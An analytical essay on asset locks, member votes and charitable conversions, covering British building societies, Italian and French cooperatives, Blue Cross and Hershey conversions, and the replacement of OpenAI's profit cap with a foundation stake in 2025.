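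Member apathy also leaves power with the board on questions that have no minimum turnout. In 2026 James Sherwin-Smith stood for Nationwide's board as a member-nominated candidate, which requires the support of 250 members, according to Nationwide's *Our Annual General Meeting*. He lost by 532,151 votes to 75,939, with the votes against him coming from about 3 per cent of the membership. The society had told members that he lacked relevant experience, and its "quick vote" let them approve all the board's candidates at once but did not include him. Norman reports that no member had won a seat in 25 years.

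A board can also make very large decisions without asking members. In 2024 Nationwide agreed to pay £2.9 billion for Virgin Money, a bank that had absorbed the remains of Northern Rock. The purchase would increase Nationwide's assets by a third. Under the 1997 Act, members must approve an acquisition if it costs at least 15 per cent of the society's own funds and most of the acquired business is unrelated to home loans. Nationwide held no vote. Armstrong (2024), writing for the campaign against the purchase in *Make your membership vote count at Nationwide's AGM in July*, argued that the deal met both conditions and complained that Nationwide had refused a request for a special meeting.

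The Act leaves the test about home loans to "the opinion of the board", and failing to hold a vote does not invalidate the purchase. The Coventry society also bought the Co-operative Bank without a members' vote. City AM reports that both societies pointed to surveys in which members supported the deals.

The defences of the 1990s were meant to stop members from taking the reserves, and they do little to stop a board from spending them.

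### Transfers to another mutual

Since 2009, a building society that needs a stronger partner has also been able to transfer its business to a subsidiary of another kind of mutual, such as a cooperative or a friendly society (a mutual that provides insurance and savings). The Building Societies (Funding) and Mutual Societies (Transfers) Act 2007, often called the Butterfill Act, allows the Treasury to make such transfers easier. Savers and borrowers still vote separately, but Better Regulation's *Article 5 The transfer resolution* shows that the extra tests for conversions and takeovers, including the 50 per cent minimum turnout, do not apply.

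The easier rules make sense if the business remains mutual, but the Act did not guarantee this. Britannia, whose members had voted against conversion, joined the Co-operative Group's financial business in 2009. Outside investors took control of the Co-operative Bank in 2013, so Britannia's former members became customers of an investor-owned bank until the Coventry society bought it. In 2011 the Kent Reliance society moved its business into a new bank. The American private equity firm J.C. Flowers took 40 per cent of the bank, and a mutual owned by the society's former members took the rest.

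The regulator can also override these defences if a society is in serious trouble. To protect people's savings, it can direct the society to transfer its business to another society, another kind of mutual or an existing company, and can allow the board to approve the transfer without a members' vote.

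## Reserves that the law forbids members to share out

The British defences make a conversion harder to win or less rewarding, but enough members can still vote one through. In a typical Italian cooperative, the reserves are indivisible, which means that members cannot share them out even by unanimous vote, whether the cooperative carries on, converts or closes.

### How the Italian lock works

A 1947 Italian law offered tax advantages only to cooperatives whose rules limited dividends, barred members from sharing out the reserves and sent anything left on closure to a public purpose. In 1977 Parliament exempted from company tax any profit that a cooperative put into reserves, as long as its members could never receive the money in any form. Parliament has since reduced the exemption, so cooperatives now pay tax on part of the profit they keep.

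A 1992 law added cooperative funds, which invest in new and growing cooperatives. The national federations of cooperatives run most of these funds. Each cooperative pays 3 per cent of its yearly profit into a fund, and the fund also receives whatever is left when a cooperative closes.

Suppose the members of a cooperative have paid in €100,000 and the business has built up €2 million of indivisible reserves over thirty years. If it closes, it pays its debts, returns the €100,000 to the members and sends the €2 million to a fund. If it converts into an ordinary company, it owes the fund the same €2 million. A law of 2000 closed a loophole by requiring the same payment from a cooperative that only removes the ban on sharing out reserves from its rules.

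Members therefore get no windfall, and the new company would also lose the money it runs on. As with Nationwide's charitable assignment, someone else has a claim to the money and a reason to enforce it. The tax exemption also weakens the members' moral case for a payout, because other taxpayers helped build the reserves.

The same principle applies to Italy's local cooperative banks, which must put at least 70 per cent of their yearly profit into reserves. In the speech *La riforma delle Banche di Credito Cooperativo*, Barbagallo (2018), the Bank of Italy's head of supervision, listed the duty to retain profits and the ban on distributing reserves among the rules that keep these banks local and mutual.

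### The French version

French law is similar on closure but less strict on conversion. Under the general law on cooperatives, also from 1947, a cooperative that closes returns its members' shares at face value and passes the rest to other cooperatives or to causes of general interest. A cooperative that wants to become an ordinary company needs official permission, which it can get only if its survival or growth depends on the change. Members still cannot share out the reserves that were restricted before the conversion until ten years after it.

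After that, shareholders can presumably take the reserves. At 5 per cent interest, €1 received in ten years is worth 61 cents today, so a patient member could still gain a good deal from converting. The French lock therefore depends heavily on officials refusing permission, whereas the Italian one removes the payout automatically.

### Asset locks in Britain

British law has asset locks too, mainly for businesses that exist to serve a community. Parliament created the community interest company in 2004. It can pay outside shareholders no more than 35 per cent of its distributable profits. Its owners cannot turn it into an ordinary company, and if it closes, any surplus goes to another body with a similar lock. This is the closest British equivalent to a profit cap, although it limits each year's dividends rather than an investor's total return. In 2014 the government removed a second limit,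 on the dividend per share, to make it easier to attract investors.

A community benefit society also trades for the good of a community, for example by running a village shop or pub, but it gives each member one vote. According to the Law Commission (2025), the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, a society can adopt a lock when it registers or by a later vote. The later vote needs three quarters of votes in favour on a 50 per cent turnout and then a simple majority at a second meeting, the same as a vote to convert into a company. A society that has adopted the lock can never alter it.

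The society can then use its assets only for the community, for a few administrative purposes such as repaying members' withdrawable shares, or for transfers to a charity or another asset-locked body. The Financial Conduct Authority, which keeps the register, can order a society to comply and can make an officer who knowingly took part in a breach repay the loss.

The regulator's guidance already says that no community benefit society may give its assets to members when it dissolves or converts. The Law Commission concluded that these societies' assets are all locked in practice, and provisionally proposed applying the formal rules and enforcement powers to all of them.

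Ordinary cooperatives have no statutory lock on their reserves, because they exist mainly to benefit their members. Co-operatives UK (2025), the sector's trade body, complains that founders must choose between a cooperative without a lock and a community benefit society that cannot be run for its members' benefit.

Parliament tried to fill this gap after the failed sale of the insurer LV=. According to the Association of Financial Mutuals' *Commons votes to support legislation for mutuals and friendly societies*, the bill was largely a reaction to that bid, and its sponsors narrowed it considerably before the main Commons debate. The *Co-operatives, Mutuals and Friendly Societies Act 2023* allows the Treasury to make regulations letting a mutual lock some or all of its assets. When HM Treasury backed the bill, it stressed that the lock would be optional.

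Drafting the bill showed how hard it is to lock the assets of an organization that exists for its members. The first version allowed a mutual to spend locked assets on its own stated purposes. The bill's sponsor told a Commons committee that someone could argue that paying out the surplus on conversion benefited members and so fell within those stated purposes (Parallel Parliament, 2022). The committee considered an amendment to address this, and the final Act allows spending only on purposes of a kind that the Treasury has approved.

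When the Law Commission consulted on cooperatives, the Treasury had not yet made any regulations. The commission proposed that cooperatives wanting a lock could use the rules for community benefit societies. It also suggested letting societies entrench rules, so that changing them would take a larger majority than the law now requires. Societies cannot now raise the threshold for their own conversion. An entrenched rule would be more flexible than a lock, but a large enough majority could still repeal it. Co-operatives UK's *Law Commission* reports that the final proposals will not appear until early 2027.

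An asset lock is harder to apply to friendly societies. The Law Commission's *Review of the Friendly Societies Acts 1974 and 1992* (2025) warned that a lock could restrict a society's ability to make distributions or pay interest, and would be difficult to fit into existing regulation and tax rules. In its consultation, the Law Commission (2025) asked about with-profits policies. Their holders expect a share of the surplus, as at AXA, so a strict lock could take away part of what they paid for. The main recommendations in the Law Commission's *Friendly societies* (2026), published in September, do not include an asset lock.

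The table compares the locks now in force.

| Form | On closure | On conversion into an ordinary company |
|---|---|---|
| Typical Italian cooperative | Reserves go to a cooperative fund | Reserves go to a cooperative fund |
| French cooperative | Reserves go to other cooperatives or good causes | Needs official permission; reserves frozen for ten years |
| Community interest company | Surplus goes to another locked body | Not allowed |
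| Community benefit society | Assets go to a similar body | Members cannot receive the assets |
| Ordinary British cooperative | Depends on its rules | Members can vote to convert, and no statutory lock protects the reserves |

### Italy's 2016 exit

Members of Italian cooperatives could not remove the lock on reserves, but in 2016 the state removed it for some cooperative banks. Many cooperative banks were in trouble. Bodellini (2017) reports that problem loans, after provisions, had reached 13 per cent of their lending, and that about a quarter of the banks were above 17 per cent. In February 2016 the government issued a decree that required every cooperative bank to join a group under a parent company. Barbagallo (2016), in *Misure urgenti concernenti la riforma delle banche di credito cooperativo*, told parliament that the decree's measures were meant to make the banking system more stable.

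According to Fisac Cgil, a bank workers' union, the decree also let a bank with reserves of at least €200 million stay outside the groups if it paid an extraordinary tax of 20 per cent on those reserves. The federations of cooperatives had spent a year working on the reform with the finance ministry and the Bank of Italy, and their disagreement with the government was over this option.

Parliament rewrote this part before it passed the decree into law in April. The final terms are in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge del 08/04/2016 n. 49* (2016):

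- A bank had 60 days to apply to move its banking business into a company. Several banks could apply together, as long as one of them had net assets of more than €200 million.
- The cooperative paid the state 20 per cent of its net assets at the end of 2015. This was a slightly wider base than reserves, because net assets include the capital that members paid in.
- The cooperative survived as a non-bank that owned shares in the new company. It had to keep the rest of its reserves indivisible and offer its members services such as financial education.
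- Members who disagreed had no right to leave and be repaid. If the cooperative broke the conditions, it would lose its assets to a cooperative fund.

Suppose a bank had net assets of €250 million, of which members had paid in €10 million. It had these choices:

| Choice | Payment | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Join a group | None | €250 million, with the bank under a parent company's direction |
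| Use the exit within 60 days | €50 million to the state | €200 million in the cooperative, still locked |
| Leave a group later and convert | €240 million to a cooperative fund | €10 million |

Unlike members in the British windfalls, the members received nothing from the exit. The state benefited, collecting €50 million in the example, and so did the bank's management, which could run an ordinary company and bring in outside shareholders. The cooperative funds lost their claim to the €240 million they would have received from a normal conversion. Cambiano, a cooperative bank in Tuscany, used the exit to move its business into a company.

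One defence of the 20 per cent payment is that the state was recovering part of the tax it had waived on condition that the reserves stayed in a cooperative. But earlier members had left the money in the bank under one set of rules, and the government and Parliament replaced those rules in less than two months.

The reform also changed control at banks that stayed. According to the Camera dei deputati's *La riforma delle banche di credito cooperativo* (2016), a parliamentary briefing, the parent company could appoint or remove up to a majority of a member bank's directors if it gave reasons. The bill originally allowed this only in exceptional cases, but a committee removed that limit. The cooperative banks together had to own most of the parent, which kept control within the sector. The members of any one bank had less control than before, and they still could not share out its reserves.

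A statutory lock seems to protect reserves from members but not from parliament. The clearer example is Britain, where a new Act in 1986 led to members taking nearly everything. Italy's Parliament opened its lock only briefly, for a few banks, and kept the money away from members. One reason may be that the Italian federations ran the funds that stood to lose, so they had a motive to object and a seat at the negotiations. In Britain, the building societies' trade body had asked for looser rules, and nobody represented future members.

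### The horizon problem

A ban on sharing out reserves may do harm even when it works, if it discourages members from investing. Eirik Furubotn and Svetozar Pejovich made this argument around 1970 in their work on Yugoslavia's worker-managed firms, where workers shared the income but could not sell or withdraw the assets.

Suppose a worker can take £1 home or agree to leave it in the firm. If she takes it home and saves it at an interest rate r, she earns interest every year and still has the £1 when she leaves. If she leaves it in the firm, she shares in the extra income for the T years until she goes, and then gets nothing back. The investment is worthwhile for her only if its yearly return R is at least:

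R = r/(1 − (1+r)^−T)

This is the break-even formula for conversion, with a windfall of £1 and a yearly loss of R. The last column below allows for a tax exemption like Italy's. It assumes that money paid out is taxed at 30 per cent and money the firm keeps is untaxed, so the worker gives up only 70p for each £1 the firm invests.

| Years until the member leaves | Return needed at 5% interest | Return needed with the tax exemption |
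|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1% | 16.2% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| 30 | 6.5% | 4.6% |

An outside investor who could sell the stake would accept any return above 5 per cent, but a member with ten years left would turn down a project that earned 10 per cent, unless the tax exemption applied. Economists call this the horizon problem, and it should be worst in firms with many members close to retirement.

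The argument assumes that members decide how much profit to keep. In Italy's cooperative banks the amount is mostly set by law, and in large building societies the board decides it. Members may also have reasons to invest that the formula leaves out, such as keeping their jobs.

Members of a worker cooperative could still get round a ban on sharing out reserves by paying themselves so much that little profit was left to keep. In Italy they do not seem to have done so. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) found that between 1982 and 1994 wages were on average 14 per cent lower in worker-owned firms than in conventional ones, while employment was more stable. In France, *Productivity, Capital, and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms* (Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago, 2012) found that worker cooperatives were at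 least as productive as other firms. Neither result directly tests the horizon problem, and people who choose to join a cooperative may be unusually patient. But if members were underinvesting in their firms, one would expect lower productivity.

The cooperative banks had a different problem, which was raising new capital. They had put most of their profits into reserves for decades, so too little saving was hardly the cause of their losses. Bodellini cites a study that found them more exposed to the crisis than shareholder-owned banks. When the loans went bad, a bank with locked reserves had few sources of new money, because outside investors could not expect a share of the reserves or many votes. According to Fisac Cgil, one purpose of the 2016 groups was to give the banks access to capital from outside the cooperative sector.

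This limits how far the Italian model could help an AI developer. Indivisible reserves work best in a business that can fund its growth from its own profits, as cooperatives and building societies did. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars from investors long before it had any profits to put into such reserves.

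## Charitable assets and the price of conversion

When an American charity becomes a business, it has no owners who can share out its value. The value has to stay in charitable use and usually goes to a new charity called a conversion foundation. The law therefore rules out payouts like the ones British building society members voted for. But someone still has to decide how much the charity is worth, who will run the foundation, and whether the conversion should happen.

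### Property held for a purpose

A charitable trust is property that trustees must use for a stated public purpose. If a donor leaves $1 million to educate orphans in a small town, the trustees control the money but cannot keep it or spend it on roads. No particular orphan can claim a share, because the trust is for whichever children need it at the time.

If the purpose stops making sense, for example because the town has no orphans left, a court can approve a new purpose close to the donor's original one, such as helping children in foster care. Lawyers call this rule cy-près, from an old French phrase for "as near as possible". Brody (2005), in *The Charity in Bankruptcy and Ghosts of Donors Past, Present, and Future*, distinguishes it from equitable deviation, which courts use when the purpose still makes sense but the donor's instructions now obstruct it in a way the donor did not foresee.

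Courts can be strict about when a charitable purpose has failed. In 1909 the chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine created a trust for a school for poor white orphan boys. Brody's *Whose Public?* describes how a series of cy-près rulings later opened the school to poor children of any race and either sex. In 1963 a court also let the trust spend $50 million of surplus income on a medical school, with the attorney general's consent. But in 1999 a judge refused to let the trust spend $25 million a year on training teachers of at-risk children, although it had $608 million of unspent income. The Hersheys had wanted the school to care for as many children as the income allowed, and it could still do that.

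Many charities are corporations rather than trusts, and their boards may have more freedom. According to Brody, it is unsettled whether such a charity needs a court's approval to put unrestricted gifts to a new use. Ricker College in Maine went bankrupt and stopped teaching, but its corporation survived, and the trustees wanted to spend a bequest on scholarships. A lower court applied cy-près and awarded the money to three other colleges. Maine's highest court sided with the trustees, holding that cy-près did not apply because the corporation still existed and could carry out the gift's purpose.

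The people a charity serves can rarely sue its board. The state attorney general acts for them, using a power that descends from the English king's role as protector of charities. Frost (2002), in *Financing Public Health Through Nonprofit Conversion Foundations*, explains that this is necessary because a nonprofit has no shareholders. When a company is for sale, its directors bargain on behalf of shareholders, who can reject a bad price, but when a nonprofit is for sale, nobody with money at stake checks the price. Frost worked for Kentucky's attorney general on one of these cases, so he may favour strong enforcement. Brody is more sceptical, and notes that few attorneys general have the funding or the inclination to police charities aggressively.

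### How a health insurer converts

Some of the largest conversions involved Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, nonprofit health insurers that each served a state or region. Plans in more than a dozen states had converted by 2003, according to *In This Issue* (Gray 2003).

Frost describes how a conversion should work in theory. Suppose a nonprofit insurer is worth $500 million to its community, and a company that could run it more cheaply would pay up to $600 million. At a price of $550 million, both sides gain, and a foundation can spend the income from the money on health care that the new owner will not provide. This depends on the insurer's board knowing what the business is worth and trying to get the best price.

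Blue Cross of California at first paid nothing to charity. Under state law, a nonprofit that converted had to make charitable donations over time equal to its full value, and about 25 companies had done so, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Blue Cross instead kept its nonprofit status, and in 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold some of the subsidiary's shares to the public. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) records that regulators approved the restructuring and only later decided that it had failed to protect the charitable assets.

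Blue Cross then offered $100 million. Gary Mendoza, the state's commissioner of corporations, rejected it as far too little, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. The share sale had brought Blue Cross $517 million, according to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, and in 1996 Blue Cross still owned 80 per cent of WellPoint. If the public had bought the other 20 per cent, the remaining stake was worth about $2.1 billion at the same price, about twenty times the offer.

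The state hired its own consultants to value the company, and the two sides kept negotiating. Blue Cross eventually gave all its assets, more than $3.2 billion in cash and WellPoint shares, to two new foundations. The California Endowment received $900 million at first and the California HealthCare Foundation $2.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. These add up to $3 billion, the figure in the plan that Blue Cross and WellPoint announced in February 1996. Changes in the share price may explain the difference from the $3.2 billion total.

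Kentucky also acted late, but recovered much less. Its Blue Cross plan merged with Anthem, an Indiana insurer, in 1993. No state law required advance approval of such a deal, so the attorney general had to sue afterwards. Anthem settled for $45 million, which paid for a new health foundation. A settlement reflects each side's chance of losing in court as well as the value of the business, so the public probably received less than the plan was worth. California's regulators were in a stronger position because the nonprofit still owned most of the shares.

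| Blue Cross plan | What happened first | What charity received |
|---|---|---|
| California | Offered $100 million | More than $3.2 billion |
| Kentucky | Merged with Anthem in 1993 | $45 million, after a lawsuit |
| Connecticut | Merged with Anthem in 1997 | About $41 million, after lawsuits |
| Colorado | Anthem promised at least $100 million | $155 million |

In Connecticut the plan had legally been a mutual since 1984, but its founding document required it to operate exclusively for the social welfare of the state's residents. The state cited that requirement to argue that the assets belonged to charity. A private law firm took over the case after the attorney general had to step aside because the insurer had helped his office with a lawsuit against tobacco companies.

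The price of Colorado's plan rose because another insurer made a bid. It might have risen further, but under the terms of a loan from Anthem, the plan would owe Anthem a $6 million fee and half the difference between the bids if it accepted a higher one. WellPoint had offered $266 million, $111 million more than Anthem's final price, so Anthem's half would have been about $55 million. WellPoint withdrew when the plan would not say whether it would enforce these terms.

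### Maryland refuses CareFirst

CareFirst was the nonprofit parent of the Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia. In November 2001 it agreed to convert to a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion, later raised to $1.37 billion. CareFirst would issue all its new shares to foundations in the three places, which would immediately sell them to WellPoint. Under Maryland law, the insurance commissioner could approve the deal only if it was in the public interest. The public had to receive fair value, and officers could gain nothing except pay for continuing to work.

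The commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the deal on 5 March 2003. His agency, the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003), published a report based on 85,000 pages of documents and more than 100 hours of testimony.

The agency found the price too low. Blackstone, the investment firm that advised the state, valued CareFirst at $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion, which was $80 million to $280 million more than the offer. Six months earlier, Blackstone's four methods had produced values from $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion, and the share prices of similar insurers had since fallen from about 17 to 13 times their expected earnings. Partly because such estimates are uncertain, the agency treated a proper auction as the best evidence of value and used the formulas only as a check.

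CareFirst had not held a proper auction. Its board asked for no valuation before inviting bids. Trigon, a Virginia insurer, initially bid more than WellPoint. CareFirst encouraged WellPoint to raise its bid but never asked Trigon to do the same, and WellPoint won by matching Trigon's opening price. CareFirst's chief executive said the company would rely on regulators to make sure the price was fair. The bank that advised the board stood to earn $13 million, most of which depended on its finding the price fair.

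Managers' pay had distorted the sale as well. A consultant had suggested $8.6 million for the chief executive, and the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Big Fish Gets Away But WellPoint Is Still Set on Growing* reports planned severance payments totaling $117 million. WellPoint's chief executive testified that the bonuses were a condition of buying the company, and a Trigon executive testified that he had called them "greedy, stupid and illegal". When the two companies removed some of the bonuses in January 2003, WellPoint raised its price. The bonuses had therefore come at least partly out of what the foundations would receive. The agency considered later bonuses for staying two years illegal too, because they matched the old severance payments and were not pay for work done.

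CareFirst argued, as the British building societies had, that it needed more capital. The state's experts found that it could pay for its ordinary investments and lacked money only for buying other insurers. Its market share in Maryland was already nearly three times that of its closest rival, so competition law might have blocked some of those purchases. The board had hardly discussed what would be lost by giving up nonprofit status, although the charter of CareFirst's Maryland plan committed the plan to providing insurance at minimum cost.

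The agency had less evidence that customers would suffer. WellPoint refused to provide data on how it set prices, and the agency counted the refusal against the company. The agency accepted that WellPoint was well managed and might have brought some benefits.

WellPoint dropped its bid for CareFirst the following month. In May, Maryland passed a law that barred CareFirst from converting for at least five years and changed the membership of its board, according to the Delaware Department of Insurance (2016). Brody thinks the law gave state officials extraordinary power over a private organization. CareFirst's Delaware affiliate also objected and negotiated to take back control of its board.

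### Hershey's abandoned sale

By 2002 the Hershey Trust owned 31 per cent of the shares in Hershey Foods and, through a special class of stock, held 77 per cent of the votes. The stake made up about half of the trust's assets. A fall in the share price in the 1970s had forced the trustees to sell land to pay the bills of the school it funds, and the school had taken fewer children. In December 2001 an official in the Pennsylvania attorney general's office suggested that the trust should diversify. In July 2002 the trust announced that it would consider selling the company.

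The town of Hershey protested. Workers feared for their jobs, and one resident did not see why the town "should be ruined so underprivileged kids can be privileged". The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to block any sale without a judge's approval, and said he had never meant for the trust to sell the company. He argued in his petition that the public was the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so he could protect the public from job losses that a charity's decisions might cause.

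A judge granted a temporary injunction on 4 September, and an appeal court upheld it two weeks later. Just before the appeal ruling, the chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company and promised to keep jobs in the area. The trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale. Pennsylvania then passed a law requiring court approval for any future sale, and Fisher, who had lost the election, helped reshape the trust's board.

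The trust's 31 per cent stake would have brought about $3.9 billion. Wrigley's offer was 42 per cent above the market price, so about $1.1 billion of this was a premium that the trust could not have earned by selling shares gradually. The school spent $93,000 a year on each of its 1,200 pupils, or $112 million a year, so the premium would have run it for about ten years. The trustees objected that 36 per cent of their assets would still have been in one company. The school already had $850 million it had not managed to spend, so the extra money would have helped children only if the school had expanded.

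One appeal judge dissented, arguing that an attorney general could not act as a co-trustee before the trustees had decided to sell. Brody agrees that Pennsylvania overreached, and calls the case an example of parochialism. The trust existed for poor children, most of whom had no say, while the people who wanted to keep the factory could vote for governor. A promise to benefit all of humanity would depend on officials who likewise answer to the voters of one state.

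### The case for conversion endowments

Conversions have created some of the world's largest charities. Salamon (2014), in *Philanthropication thru Privatization*, counted more than 500 foundations in 21 countries that received money from the sale or transfer of public or partly public assets. Together they held at least $135 billion. They include Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, the foundations formed from Italy's savings banks, and nearly 200 American health foundations.

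Salamon argues that ordinary privatization hurts a small group immediately, while its benefits are spread thinly over many years or disappear into the government's budget. If the proceeds go into a permanent endowment, the people affected can see what they are getting in return and are less likely to oppose the sale. Unlike the British windfalls, an endowment also leaves something for later generations.

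Salamon found that giving a foundation an endowment generally produces better results than giving it a stream of income, even one secured by contract or law. That counts against profit caps and windfall clauses, which promise a share of future profits. He also found that foundations usually end up with more if they receive shares and sell them later than if they receive cash.

Several of these foundations helped pay for the study. Its total also measures only the foundations' assets, which are a poor guide to whether the public received full value. Kentucky's $45 million and California's $3.2 billion both count as successes on this measure.

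Money may also be a poor substitute for the original organization. Maryland's consultants estimated that a $1 billion endowment would provide $40 million to $47 million a year. That could pay to insure about 12,000 people whom ordinary insurers would not cover. CareFirst had already pushed several thousand people into the state's programme for such customers when it closed one of its health plans. A few more decisions like that by a new owner could have used up the foundation's income.

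Holding shares in the converted company tends to make a foundation richer, but it also ties the foundation to the company. Salamon found that most conversion foundations were meaningfully independent of the companies they came from, "with some notable exceptions". The founders of Reader's Digest gave company stock to seven charities that supported museums and other institutions, and company executives dominated the charities' boards. The stock fell sharply in the 1990s and the company cut its dividends. In 2001 New York's attorney general persuaded the charities to dissolve, which left the institutions free to reinvest $1.7 billion.

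In 1969 Congress generally barred private foundations from owning more than 20 per cent of any one business, because it feared that a foundation with a controlling stake would put the company's interests ahead of its charitable work. The limit did not apply to the Hershey Trust, because Congress made an exception for organizations that support a school. OpenAI's foundation, as a large shareholder in OpenAI, has a similar conflict between protecting the company's value and pursuing its charitable purpose.

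Politicians can also try to control a foundation. In Colorado, the governor persuaded the new foundation's board to let him appoint its directors without a public process. After consumer groups objected, he agreed to choose from candidates nominated by a community committee. New York's legislature went further, allowing the Empire Blue Cross plan to convert on condition that 95 per cent of the proceeds went directly to the state. Opponents challenged the arrangement in court. An attorney general is in an awkward position to defend the public's claim when the state government is taking the money.

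## OpenAI's profit cap and its replacement

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it dropped its profit cap ten years later, someone had to judge what the charity was giving up and whether it was getting a fair exchange, as with the American health insurers. This judgment is harder to check than Maryland's, because OpenAI has not published most of the caps or the number of extra shares the charity may receive.

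### Who got paid first

In March 2019 OpenAI created a partnership, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit and moved most of its staff there. Investors and employees became limited partners, who shared in the profits, while the nonprofit's board controlled the business.

The limited partners would receive returns first, up to a cap that each had agreed to in advance. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and OpenAI co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, had their returns capped at 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, so the nonprofit was supposed to receive most of the money even though it would be paid last.

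Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps and that Microsoft was not part of the first round. OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's terms, so outsiders could not check them.

Several rules protected the nonprofit's role. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without one could vote on payouts or other decisions where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Investors and staff agreed in writing that the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. But OpenAI warned in its 2019 announcement that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

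The cap was therefore a contractual lock, and its survival depended on the nonprofit's board.

### Pressure on the cap

A cap doesn't limit investors' returns until a company becomes very valuable. By October 2025 OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. Anyone who had invested when it was worth less than $5 billion would have had a hundredfold gain if later share issues had not reduced their percentage of the company. The earliest investors were probably getting close to their limit. In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would raise the cap by 20 per cent a year from 2025. After ten such rises, a 100-fold cap becomes a 619-fold cap.

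Employees showed their power in November 2023, after the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors considered suing, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him but could not keep the company running without the people who objected.

New investors attached conditions to their money. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

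OpenAI publicly cited competition as its reason for replacing the cap. In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people. It no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". He noted that Anthropic and xAI were already public benefit corporations, and said OpenAI would need hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps eventually trillions.

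This argument is weaker than it looks. If many companies compete, none is likely to earn enough to reach the cap, so keeping it would cost investors little. The cap matters most if one company comes to dominate, which is the case it was written for. But investors choosing between OpenAI and an uncapped rival could still prefer the rival, even if they thought the cap would probably never apply. Competition for capital is therefore a better reason to drop the cap than competition for customers.

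OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have removed the nonprofit's control as well. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that funded work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and several nonprofit advocates, cites press reports from January 2025 that put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. That was between 9 and 19 per cent of the company, depending on the valuation used.

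In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. On 5 May OpenAI gave way on control and announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It still planned to remove the profit cap. OpenAI later replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

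### What the charity received

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The profit-making arm, by then a limited liability company, became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

The foundation received 26 per cent of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. All now own the same kind of ordinary stock, with no cap on returns.

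The foundation holds a warrant that gives it more shares only if the share price is more than ten times its starting level after 15 years. The further the price is above that threshold, the more shares the foundation gets. OpenAI has called this "significant additional equity" but has not said how many shares that is. The company started at about $500 billion, so it would have to be worth at least about $5 trillion for the warrant to pay out, and more if it has issued new shares by then.

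The foundation can appoint the company's directors through control shares called Class N, which only it holds. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that these shares are separate from its 26 per cent stake, so the foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
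|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's money | About 2% of the equity, plus everything above the caps | About 9% to 19% | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Charity's control | Ran the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can block decisions on safety |
| Mission ahead of profit | In everything | No | On safety and security only |

The 2 per cent figure comes from a 2023 press report that Not For Private Gain cites. OpenAI has never confirmed it.

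### A simplified comparison

If investors put in $1 billion under a 100-fold cap and nobody else has a claim on the company, they receive the first $100 billion of value and the charity receives the rest. If the charity holds a 26 per cent stake instead, it receives 26 per cent of the value, whatever the total.

If the company is worth $80 billion, the charity would have received nothing under the cap, because investors would not yet have reached their limit, while its stake is worth $20.8 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the charity would have received $900 billion under the cap, and its stake is worth $260 billion.

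Call the total value V and the sum of all the capped claims C. The charity received V − C under the old arrangement, or nothing if V was below C. It now receives 0.26V. The two are equal when:

V = C/(1 − 0.26)

If C is $100 billion, the charity does better with the stake below a break-even point of about $135 billion and better with the cap above it.

The charity could not know the company's value in advance, so the odds matter too. Suppose the company could end up worth only $80 billion or $1 trillion. On average, the cap is worth more to the charity than its replacement if the chance of the $1 trillion outcome is above about 3 per cent. Judged by this example alone, the exchange was very bad for the charity.

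### What the example leaves out

The example has only one group of investors, but OpenAI raised far more than $1 billion and gave later investors and employees their own capped claims, all of which came ahead of the charity. If later investors had put in another $50 billion under a tenfold cap, they would be owed up to $500 billion. That would raise C to $600 billion and the break-even point to about $811 billion.

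| Company's total value | Charity's share, $1 billion invested at 100-fold | Charity's share, with $50 billion more at tenfold | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | 0 | 0 | $20.8 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | 0 | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $811 billion | $711 billion | $211 billion | $211 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $400 billion | $260 billion |

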